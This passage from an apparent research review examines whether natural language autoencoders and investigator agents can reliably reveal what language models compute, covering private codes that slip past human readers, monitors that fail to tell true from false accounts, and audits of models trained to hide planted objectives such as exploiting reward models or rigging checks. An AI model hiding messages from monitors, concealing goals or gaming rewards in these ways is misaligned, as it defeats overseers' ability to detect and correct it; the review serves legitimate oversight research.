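| Claude's usual guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

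Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the difference in reconstruction between the NLAs but left a tenfold difference in plausibility. Anyone choosing between the trained NLAs by FVE would have had little reason to avoid the one whose claims were almost all false.

It is less clear how false text allows such good reconstruction. Claude usually quoted the end of the passage correctly even when told to lie, and what an explanation says about the last token matters most for the reconstruction. Even a false story about Portuguese fishing villages suggests a traditional craft, which any reader might notice. Zhang and Turner suggest that Claude's falsehoods may also have varied with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor learned to decode. That would be a private code, but they did not test the explanations on an independent reader, which might have settled the matter.

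In a companion experiment, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and it disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. When they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries instead, 9% of explanations still mentioned the city after 100 rounds, and 0.6% after 200. Explanations have a length limit, so a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without improving the reconstruction. But a false statement that changes with the activation can improve the reconstruction, so training may not remove it.

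### Private codes in artificial texts

Hiskias Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) has the clearest evidence that private codes form. Dingeto generated short stories and marketplace scenes by filling in a template, so the content of each text was known exactly. Small NLAs then described a target model's activations from partway through the texts.

To find out which claims the reconstruction depended on, Dingeto changed them one at a time and measured the drop in a reconstruction score *s*, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

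$$\Delta(c) = s(z) - s(z \text{ with claim } c \text{ changed})$$

A claim is grounded if the drop exceeds a small threshold. Suppose a story contains a lantern, but the explanation mentions a mirror instead. If changing "mirror" to "kettle" worsens the rebuilt activation by more than the threshold, the mirror claim is grounded but false, so it is a candidate for a code.

All five runs with standard training produced wording of this kind. The share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. Dingeto then gave the explanations to an independent reconstructor that had never processed the pair's text. In slots with suspected codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor. Another independent reconstructor, trained on sentences with different phrasing and word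 order, gave almost the same results.

In the marketplace texts, one code used a slot whose content came later in the text than the activation. The target had not yet processed that content, so the sentence could not have described it. The pair was using the sentence to carry other information. These NLAs developed codes even though they were first trained on correct descriptions.

Codes may form more easily in this setting than in ordinary prose, because when everything except a few slots is fixed, a pair can give new meanings to the words in those slots without the text looking strange. Dingeto found a different problem in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims tested as grounded, though this is a lower bound because a similar check succeeded only 28% of the time in detecting a topic known to be present. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing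 but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to come mostly from the general subject. Dingeto concludes that the missing details were largely absent from the activation, which is a different failure from stating them in code.

### Rewording the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own NLAs for hidden meaning by shuffling the passages of the explanations, paraphrasing them or translating them into French before the reconstructor received them. These changes should have destroyed any information the verbalizer had hidden in the order of the passages or in odd word choices. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. They conclude that there is little evidence of hidden messages, though they expect enough optimization to produce them eventually.

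Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected this, because both rewrites remove information. A person who finds two incompatible claims in an explanation will probably distrust at least one, but the reconstructor seems to benefit from having both.

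Rewording the text would probably not reveal a code like the ones in Dingeto's experiments. A paraphrase of "she picked up the mirror" still mentions a mirror. A French translation has "miroir", which a multilingual reconstructor can connect with the English word and decode in the same way. These tests detect codes that depend on the form of the text, but finding a code made of false statements requires either known facts to compare with the text or a different reader.

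### Changing the reader

Denamganaï changed the reader for two released NLAs, one for Qwen2.5-7B and one for Gemma-3-12B. Each test included one true description of a conversation and up to eight false ones that altered one or two details. A program put the NLA's explanation and all the descriptions through a reconstructor, then ranked the descriptions by how closely their rebuilt activations matched the explanation's. A gain of 0% means the explanation helped no more than one from a different conversation, and 100% means the true description always ranked first. If a verbalizer writes in a private code, the gain should be larger with its own reconstructor than with the other NLA's.

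On Qwen's explanations, Qwen's reconstructor gained 17.8% and Gemma's gained 18.1%, so there was no sign of a private code. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12.2 points more than Qwen's, which suggests that the Gemma pair shares some conventions. But when Denamganaï paraphrased the true descriptions and left the false ones alone, Qwen's reconstructor was 18 points ahead of Gemma's on the same explanations. In that test, Gemma's reconstructor did worse with the right explanation than with one from another conversation, and Denamganaï has not explained why. Both sets of explanations led to poor rankings with either reconstructor, so private codes can't be the main reason for the poor results.

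This is a weaker test of independence than Dingeto's. Both reconstructors come from NLAs released by Anthropic's researchers, and both probably learned from summaries that Claude wrote. They may have picked up the same habits of wording from Claude, including some that would mislead a person.

Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Audrey Anurin, who gave explanations from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The explanations remained usable, but the loss was equivalent to roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Anurin attributes much of the reconstruction quality to "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt", which would work for almost any reader. The loss may be due to a code, or it may occur simply because details that help rebuild one model's activation are irrelevant to another's.

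In a related experiment, *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* fitted a simple conversion from Qwen's activations to Gemma's and used Gemma's verbalizer to describe features found in Qwen. These descriptions were much closer to the Qwen verbalizer's descriptions of the same features than to its descriptions of other features. Their average similarity was 0.21 higher than for descriptions of random directions. Such a close match would be unlikely if each verbalizer used its own private vocabulary.

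In the released NLAs, ordinary false details seem to be a bigger obstacle to human readers than private codes. But all the replacement readers in these experiments were models. Bazzani and Mossing also used a machine reader when they found that Qwen3-8B could judge a writer's native language better from an NLA's explanations than from the writer's essay. People might do as well with the same explanations, or the false quotations might distract them from the clue.

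### Training text to be easy to check

Training a model to write for a machine reader has helped human readers in at least one setting. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They rewarded a larger model, the "helpful" prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then trained the verifier on solutions from both provers and repeated the cycle.

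People with limited time also checked the solutions. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, although the training used only the verifier's judgments. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them. However, training for both correctness and checkability improved the model's accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone.

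This is encouraging for interpretability, but an NLA lacks two things that probably helped. The verifier had the same task as the people, deciding whether a solution was right, and it was trained on deliberate attempts to fool it. A reconstructor never has to decide whether an explanation is true, and a false explanation that leads to a good reconstruction gets the full reward. The sneaky prover is also a warning, because as it was trained to fool a small model, people became less accurate at judging its solutions too.

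### How people misread AI reasoning

People can misread a model's text even when it contains no code and no false statements. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could tell which sentences in a model's written reasoning had influenced a later one. In one example, the model has to work out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. It restates the problem, writes "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and a few sentences later writes "Each sprint is 60 meters."

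If asked which earlier sentence led to that one, a person would probably pick the restatement, because it contains the number 60. The correct answer is the remark about breaking the problem down. When the researchers removed that remark and had the model continue from the same point, it wrote something else, while removing the restatement made no such difference.

They built 50 questions this way from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 easy mathematics problems. Each question offered four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the later sentence, and showed how the model continued without that one. The 80 participants all had university degrees, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

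Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a scientific background nor more time on a question made a measurable difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was correct on only 40% of those questions. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek's reasoning and 21% for Qwen's. Since 21% is below chance, people's intuitions about Qwen's reasoning may have been systematically wrong rather than just uninformative.

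The test is narrower than the headline result suggests. Removing a stock phrase may change only which sentence comes next, not the final answer, and the participants probably understood the arithmetic but misjudged how the model used its own text. Still, an auditor who wants to know why a model did something has to answer the same kind of question, and Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate reasoning texts rather than take them at face value. They did not test whether a language model would do better on the same questions, so the study shows a limit on how well people understand these texts but not whether machines share it.

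An NLA's explanation is even further from the target's computation than the target's written reasoning is. The target uses its written reasoning to produce what comes next, but it never processes the explanation, which a separate model writes afterwards.

### Whether a person needs to be able to read the output

Some outputs are useful even though nobody can read them. A person learns nothing from reading the thousands of weights in a probe but can measure how often the probe is right. The same reasoning could apply to any text that one model writes for another. If a monitor catches more cheating with the text than without it, and raises few false alarms, the text is useful even if a person can't understand it.

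*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposes judging research by measurable progress on test tasks instead of aiming for a complete understanding of networks. Bazzani and Mossing similarly recommend evaluating NLAs on many tests that resemble real audits and have known answers, and using a training objective closer to usefulness on such tasks. Neither work argues that people should stop reading the outputs.

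In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model explain itself through conversation, adjusting to what the person already understands, and that success be measured by what the person learns. They worry that models will develop concepts that people lack, and that people will understand the models less and less. But they concede that the approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive, because it relies on the model's cooperation. Their argument therefore supports human understanding more strongly as a goal than as a safeguard.

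Denamganaï wants readable outputs for a reason closer to safety. Researchers propose NLAs as an oversight tool because a person can read the explanations, so the tool is only as good as that person's ability to tell a true account from a false one. Denamganaï argues that better reconstruction won't produce this ability and that training has to aim for it directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* sets a similar standard for interpretability as a whole, requiring that others be able to check its account of an internal state.

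This dispute depends largely on how closely the cases with known answers resemble the ones that matter. A company can plant a kind of cheating in a model and measure how often a monitor catches it, but it cannot do this for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. No one had built a test for the badly translated training data behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies, and the researchers thought to look for it after reading the NLA's explanations. A monitor that only gave a score could have flagged the replies but would not have suggested where to look.

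Readable text also carries a risk that a bare score does not, because people tend to find a story in it. Half or more of Levy and colleagues' participants often agreed on the same wrong answer, so a second human reviewer would have been little protection. In the Russian case, the researchers could check their idea against the training data, which did not depend on the NLA. People probably don't need to be able to read what set off a routine alarm with a measured error rate. But if a company is going to retrain a model or cancel a release because of an explanation, someone has to understand the explanation well enough to know what evidence would disprove it.

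## Whether a monitor can tell a true account from a false one

Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an assistant whether her new logo infringes a competitor's trademark. An NLA explains one of the assistant's activations, and a monitor that reads only the explanation has to pick the true account of the conversation from these three:

- The user asks whether a bakery's logo infringes a trademark.
- The user asks whether a bakery's logo infringes a copyright.
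- The user asks whether a brewery's logo infringes a trademark.

If the explanation mentions a small business, its branding and a legal question, the monitor can easily match it to this conversation among a thousand others about holidays, homework and software. But the explanation fits all three accounts equally well. Matching a text to the right activation is identification, but an audit usually depends on discrimination, which means telling a true account of that activation from a close but false one. For example, an explanation about getting a check to pass is enough to identify the moment when a coding assistant edited a test, but the company needs to know whether the assistant repaired the code or rigged the check.

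### Why training for reconstruction rewards only identification

NLA training scores an explanation by the error between the rebuilt activation and the original. It doesn't test whether the explanation rules out a false account, so a correct detail raises the reward only if it reduces that error. Suppose an explanation about a holiday itinerary gives an error of 1.10, one about a bakery's copyright question gives 0.31, and one about its trademark question gives 0.30. Getting the subject right cuts the error by 0.79, and getting the area of law right cuts it by only another 0.01. The verbalizer may get a higher reward by using its limited space for a different detail. It also has no access to the accounts that a monitor will later compare, so it can't choose the detail that distinguishes them.

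In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï conjectures that this is why trained NLAs identify activations well but discriminate badly. The conjecture is not yet proven, and it can't hold everywhere, because if the details that matter to a monitor also account for much of the activation, a good reconstruction requires getting them right.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, October 2026) extends the point to claims about what an activation does. In its example, the first part of an explanation identifies an activation by linking it to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second part characterizes it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. If the first part already contains all the information the reconstructor uses, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second part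 with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt activation.

Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have refuted the explanation that the model used the Texas feature to reach its answer, because if that explanation had been wrong, the model would probably not have answered "Sacramento" after the replacement.

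One objection is that words about purpose can affect the reconstruction. Changing a reward to a penalty in an explanation produced a direction that changed which numbers Claude Opus 4.6 chose. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence came from steering the model and watching its output. They argue that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a false description that led to the same rebuilt activation. They seem right about what the score can establish, but their argument doesn't show how often real explanations are false and still score well.

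### Lineups of true and false accounts

Denamganaï ran the tests with exchanged reconstructors as part of a larger experiment that measured both identification and discrimination on real conversations between people and chatbots. Of 100 conversations, 96 were usable for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B, the two target models. For each usable conversation, the NLA explained a single activation from near the end of the assistant's reply.

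An ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-7B read each transcript and wrote short true accounts of up to four aspects: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then edited each account to make up to eight altered versions with one claim changed and up to eight with two changed. In one conversation, the user was creating a "reality-shifting adventure", and an altered version called it a "time-traveling adventure". Denamganaï kept an altered version only if its new words did not appear in the transcript and a judge model preferred the true account whichever of the two came first. The judge compared them in both orders because it tended to pick the first account it read. In the identification test, the wrong options were true accounts of other conversations.

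A monitor's score *A* is the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one, so guessing scores 0.5. But an edited sentence can look edited, and a monitor might spot the original without using any evidence. Denamganaï therefore ran each monitor again on the same accounts, with evidence from a different conversation. The score from this second run is the floor, and the gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

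$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{1 - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

For example, a judge model reading Qwen's explanations scored 0.615 against the rivals, with a floor of 0.563. The explanations added 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12% of the possible improvement.

The table gives the gains for Qwen. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account, while the rival accounts are unchanged. A dagger (†) marks a gain that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

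| Monitor | Evidence | Identification | Discrimination | Discrimination, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Transcript | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Small entailment model | Transcript | 56% | 63% | Not run |
| Judge model | Explanation | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's reconstructor | Explanation | 58% | 18% | 2%† |
| Qwen's reconstructor | Activation | 60% | 18% | 2%† |
| Linear probe | Activation | 74% | 17% | 5%† |
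| Small entailment model | Explanation | 3%† | 7%† | 3%† |

The entailment model is a small classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. Apart from that model, every monitor with access to the explanation or the activation identified the conversation well, with gains of 58% to 74%, but none did nearly as well against the rivals. Gemma's explanations helped the judge more, with gains of 26% on the original accounts and 25% on the reworded ones, but these were still only about a quarter of the judge's gain from the transcript.

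Rewording the true account removed almost all of the reconstructor's advantage, so that advantage had come mostly from the original wording, not the true claims. The judge's small gain remained, which suggests it came from the content of the explanations. But with only 96 conversations, the difference between the judge and the other monitors on the reworded accounts was not statistically significant.

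The judge used the explanations it received. As a check, Denamganaï added "It mentions zorblax" to each true account and a line about the same made-up word to the explanation, and the judge's score rose to 0.976. The judge came from a different model family than the model that wrote the accounts, and replacing it with a Qwen model made little difference.

The verbalizer may not be the cause of the whole shortfall, because some of the missing detail may be absent from the activation it reads. The linear probe uses the activation to predict a numerical summary of the transcript, then compares that prediction with each account. Using the exact summary instead would have raised the probe's gain from 17% to 81%, so the summary contained enough detail to reject most rival accounts. The probe could not recover much of that detail from one activation near the end of a reply, though a more specialised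 probe might recover more.

The comparison with the transcript is also slightly unfair, because a judge reading the same transcript had already removed the rivals that might have fooled it. The small entailment model's 63% is therefore useful evidence that even a simple reader could find most of the distinguishing facts in the transcript. No monitor could find many of them in the explanations.

### Activation oracles and the logit lens

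The same lineups can test any tool that turns an activation into text. Denamganaï tried two others, an activation oracle and the logit lens. A language model's final step converts the last layer's activation into a score for every token that could come next. The logit lens applies that step to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens (30 in this experiment). It needs no training, but it produces separate words or fragments rather than sentences.

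The activation oracle was available only for Gemma. It received one activation and the request "Describe this text", but not the candidate accounts. The judge then read each tool's output in place of the NLA's explanation.

| Text the judge read | Identification | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's NLA | 73% | 12% |
| Gemma's NLA | 77% | 26% |
| Gemma's oracle, at the NLA's layer (32) | 60% | 19% |
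| Gemma's oracle, at its usual layer (24) | 47% | 8% |
| Qwen's logit lens | 6% | 2%† |
| Gemma's logit lens | 21% | 7% |

The oracle was also better at identifying conversations than at telling true accounts from false ones, even though it was never trained to reconstruct activations. The reconstruction objective therefore can't be the only cause of the problem. A single activation may contain more information about the general subject than about the details.

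Neither comparison tested these tools under the best conditions. Oracles are trained to answer specific questions, and an auditor could ask this one directly whether the conversation concerned a trademark or a copyright. The oracle also had not been trained on layer 32. The logit lens might have done better if a language model had first turned its tokens into concepts.

The oracle and the NLA also described the same activations very differently. A judge model split their outputs into short concepts and found no support in the NLA's explanations for 71% of the oracle's concepts, and none in the oracle's outputs for 84% of the NLA's. Much of this difference may not be contradiction, since the oracle tended to describe the conversation while the NLA described the form and plan of the coming reply.

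### Why the transcript sets a ceiling

For a fact that the conversation settles, such as which area of law the bakery owner asked about, no tool that reads activations can provide more information than the transcript. The target computes the activation from the transcript, and the verbalizer writes the explanation from the activation alone. Information about the conversation can disappear at either step, but neither step can add any:

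$$I(Y; Z) \le I(Y; h) \le I(Y; T)$$

Here *Y* is whether an account is true, *T* is the transcript up to the activation, *h* is the activation, *Z* is the explanation, and *I* measures how much information one variable gives about another. Denamganaï also shows that a monitor that already has the transcript learns nothing more about such facts from the explanation.

The ceiling applies only to information, so an explanation may still help a weak reader by pointing out something it would miss in the full text. This probably explains why, in Bazzani and Mossing's tests, an NLA's explanations helped Qwen3-8B with questions that a stronger model could answer from the text.

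Activations can add information when the answer depends on the target's weights as well as the conversation. A monitor with all the weights and unlimited computing power could rerun the target on the transcript and compute every activation. A monitor without the weights may learn things from the activations that are not in the transcript, such as the secret word in the Taboo task. The case for NLAs is therefore strongest for facts about the model's own processing, which the lineups above did not test.

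### Whether a hint caused the answer

In one such test, Denamganaï gave the target models multiple-choice questions, 100 on general knowledge and 100 on potentially dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. They saw each question once without a hint and once with each of four hints: a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata, a grading function, and an answer from unauthorised access to a system.

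In one example, Qwen answered B without a hint. It switched to D when a professor's opinion pointed to D, and stayed with B when the same professor's opinion pointed to B. The hint changed the answer only in the first case, but the two transcripts look alike because in both the hint names a letter and the model gives that letter. Only the run without a hint shows whether the hint changed the answer, and the monitors did not have access to that run.

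Each monitor had to choose between an account in which the hint drove the answer and one in which the answer was the model's own. There were 388 such choices for Qwen and 630 for Gemma. A monitor could score well without any information about the model, because a hint that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the other hints often pointed to the right one. On the general-knowledge questions, a rule that chose the hint account whenever the hinted answer was wrong scored 0.82. Denamganaï therefore also scored the monitors on sets of questions where every hint was wrong and this rule did no better than chance.

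A linear probe found the information in the activation just before the answer letter. Its AUROC was 0.73 on general knowledge and 0.72 on the dangerous topics for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. Yet none of the 465 explanations of Qwen's activations at that point, or the 630 of Gemma's, mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. No monitor reading the explanations gained more than about 8%, and the activation oracle and logit lens did no better.

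The judge that read the transcript gained 17% on Qwen's questions with wrong hints, although the transcript stopped before the answer. The judge may have been guessing which hints Qwen would find persuasive. On Gemma's questions, it gained only 4%.

This failure is more serious than the one in the first lineups, because the explanations left out information that was present. At least for these two models and this task, activations held some information about whether a hint misled the model, which bears on Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion that they may hold little. The probe had an advantage, since it trained on labeled examples of exactly this distinction. Denamganaï also chose, out of nine tokens, the one where the probe worked best, so its scores for Qwen are probably a little too high.

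Sood reached a similar conclusion in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* after comparing two NLAs with linear probes. The NLAs' explanations could mention an influence on the target but did not indicate whether it had changed the outcome.

### Flipping one claim at a time

The lineups measure how much a monitor can learn from a whole explanation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto audited the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing individual claims to see which ones the reconstruction depended on.

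A language model made the edits, and each one had to leave the rest of the explanation unchanged. One model rewrote surrounding text so often that only 68% of its edits were valid, and the extra changes made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. Dingeto switched to a model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

The explanations reconstructed well, with an average score of 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 2.1% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of a 0.05 drop (margin of error 1.5% to 2.9%). The share was also low at thresholds of 0.02 (4.2%) and 0.10 (1.6%), so the choice of threshold doesn't explain the result.

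These figures are lower bounds, since a similar check found a known topic only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives about 7.5%. The two tests differ too much for this to be a proper correction, but it suggests most specific claims would still be ungrounded under a better test. The audit also doesn't measure how many claims were correct, since a grounded claim can be false. It does show that a high reconstruction score provides almost no support for any particular detail.

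As in the lineups, much of the detail seems to be missing from the activation. Dingeto found that, after correcting for guessing, a probe recovered specific facts from a single activation about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18% of the time. Later layers helped only a little. For 316 false claims with a clear one-word correction, the logit lens ranked the right word among its top 50 tokens 0.6% of the time at the NLA's layer and 10.1% of the time near the end of the network.

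Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The verbalizer learned to raise the measured score by splitting and merging its sentences, so the reward rose but the claim-flipping audit showed no improvement. Generating five explanations and keeping the one a judge considered most truthful lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

### Larger models, more activations and explanations as hypotheses

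An NLA for a frontier model might be more useful to the judge than the ones in these experiments, which used two small open models. Gemma's explanations were about twice as useful as Qwen's, but two models are too few to show a trend. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had the same weakness to a lesser degree. The text supported most of its claims about themes but only about a quarter of its claims about names and details.

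Another reply is that a careful auditor would not rely on one explanation of one activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for claims that recur across tokens, and newer NLAs take in activations from many layers. Denamganaï tested neither approach. Reading more tokens would have helped with part of the hint test, because explanations at the end of the hint mentioned the metadata or the request for an opinion. But they did so whether or not the hint changed the answer. A monitor that combined these explanations would have detected the hint, which was already visible in the transcript, but not whether it changed the answer.

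The most persuasive reply is that an explanation can be useful without being reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present NLAs as a source of audit hypotheses to be confirmed by other methods. An explanation that identifies only the general subject may be enough for this. The explanations of Opus 4.6's replies in Russian led researchers to the cause in the training data, and they did not have to be right in every detail to do so.

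Šekrst and Geld answer that the confirming step is least available where auditors need it most. Their example is the claim that a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared test conversations with real use, made prompts more realistic and steered the model, and the explanations changed as expected. These results show that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they don't show that the model believes it is being tested, because an internal signal for artificial-looking prompts would produce the same results.

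Their objection is strong for claims about beliefs and intentions, but weaker for hypotheses that predict behaviour. If the hypothesis is that an assistant cheats when a prompt mentions a deadline, an auditor can remove the deadline and check whether the assistant still cheats. Anthropic has built a system called CHIVE that runs such tests at scale. It searches transcripts for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompts and records whether the behaviour changes. The results also provide known answers for testing interpretability tools. An agent is given a transcript and a claim that a certain edit changes the behaviour, and judges whether the claim is true. It sometimes has help from an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

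Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports list identifying and characterizing claims separately, and mark characterizing claims as hypotheses until they pass a test. A program could edit a characterizing claim and check whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, researchers can steer the target with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld would also report the error rate for claims that can be checked against the text, and treat it as a minimum for claims that can't.

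Denamganaï suggests changing the training by adding true accounts and similar false ones, and directly rewarding explanations that distinguish them. This requires accounts that researchers already know to be true or false. They can write these for the contents of a conversation, and run an experiment to get them for the effect of a hint. For a model's intentions, they would have to start with models in which they had planted the intention themselves.

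## Investigator agents that use interpretability tools

Investigator agents are models that question a target model over many steps and report on its hidden behaviour. Unlike a monitor, an agent can run an experiment to check a doubtful explanation. Researchers often evaluate these agents with auditing games, in which they plant an intention in a model and count how often the agent finds it.

### A model that exploits its reward model

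One game has tested both people and agents as auditors. Its target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, which is to do whatever reward models score too highly. An auditor wins by finding this motive behind the target's habits. Reward models predict how highly people would rate an answer, and companies use their scores to train language models. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, researchers at Anthropic first trained the target on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. Afterward, the target also acted on preferences that this training had left out.

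In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of researchers play the game without knowing how the target model had been trained. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and the group that built the model graded their reports. Three teams found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour.

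Researchers can run an agent on the same auditing game many times, with and without a tool, and measure the difference, because the agent starts each run with no memory of the last. A human team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won the game 13% of the time. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the target model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

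The agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. Ten independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise which report was right. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the results may be better than they would be on a new target.

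Interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data and failed with one trained on data that lacked the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way to search for incriminating text.

### From the first question to the verdict

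Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a simpler agent from Claude Haiku 4.5 so that they could compare tools across many targets. An investigation goes as follows:

1. The agent receives instructions to find a hidden behaviour. It can always hold conversations with the target and add to the target's standing instructions, and in most runs it also has one extra tool.
2. It asks questions or calls the tool, records what it notices in a research log, and keeps a list of candidate behaviours.
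3. It tests the candidates in new conversations. A program prompts it to continue until it has written 25,000 tokens.
4. It narrows its list to ten predictions.
5. A judge model compares the predictions with the planted behaviour. The run succeeds if any of them matches.

This standard is generous because a report with one correct prediction and nine false ones counts as a full success. A real audit would have no planted answer, so the judge could grade only how well the evidence supported the report.

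### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice. Others, such as a bias toward Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, appear only in certain contexts.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training it on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train each version not to confess. Supervised fine-tuning had the model imitate answers that revealed nothing. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also penalised confessions. This produced 56 targets.

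They tested 13 tool configurations, running each one 16 times on every target, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. Three of the extra tools change how the agent gets text from the target. Text completion has the target continue raw text outside any conversation, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling makes its reply begin with chosen words. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent received all the results.

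| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

These figures come from a second round of experiments. The researchers had found that a mistake in the KTO training data made some targets write the user's lines as well as their own, so they retrained those targets and reran all the experiments.

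Five of the configurations used the target's internals. They provided labels from a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle, or one of two kinds of steering, which adds a direction to the target's activations while it writes. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the behaviour was planted | How the target learned to conceal it | Average change with internal tools |
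|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

A company that tested these tools only on the easiest targets would conclude that they help. Assisted text completion also did best on models trained on documents, succeeding 86.6% of the time after imitation training and 82.6% after KTO. On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and with KTO, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

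### The tool-to-agent gap

Full investigations take a lot of resources, so Sheshadri and colleagues used two quicker tests while developing each tool. In the first, a model read the tool's outputs and guessed the hidden behaviour without questioning the target. In the second, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

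In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it, even though it was useful. The assisted version reliably revealed certain behaviours in some document-trained targets, but agents with the unassisted version found them in only about 15% of runs. With prefilling, agents often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway, so the reply revealed nothing new. The assisted versions helped largely because they did this work for the agent.

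Tools also distracted agents from questions that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself. One planted behaviour was withholding information from users who might harm animals. Agents with chat alone found it in 60 of 64 runs, but agents with Petri's transcripts found it in 37. The transcripts helped with another behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41. Steering for honesty was harmful because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

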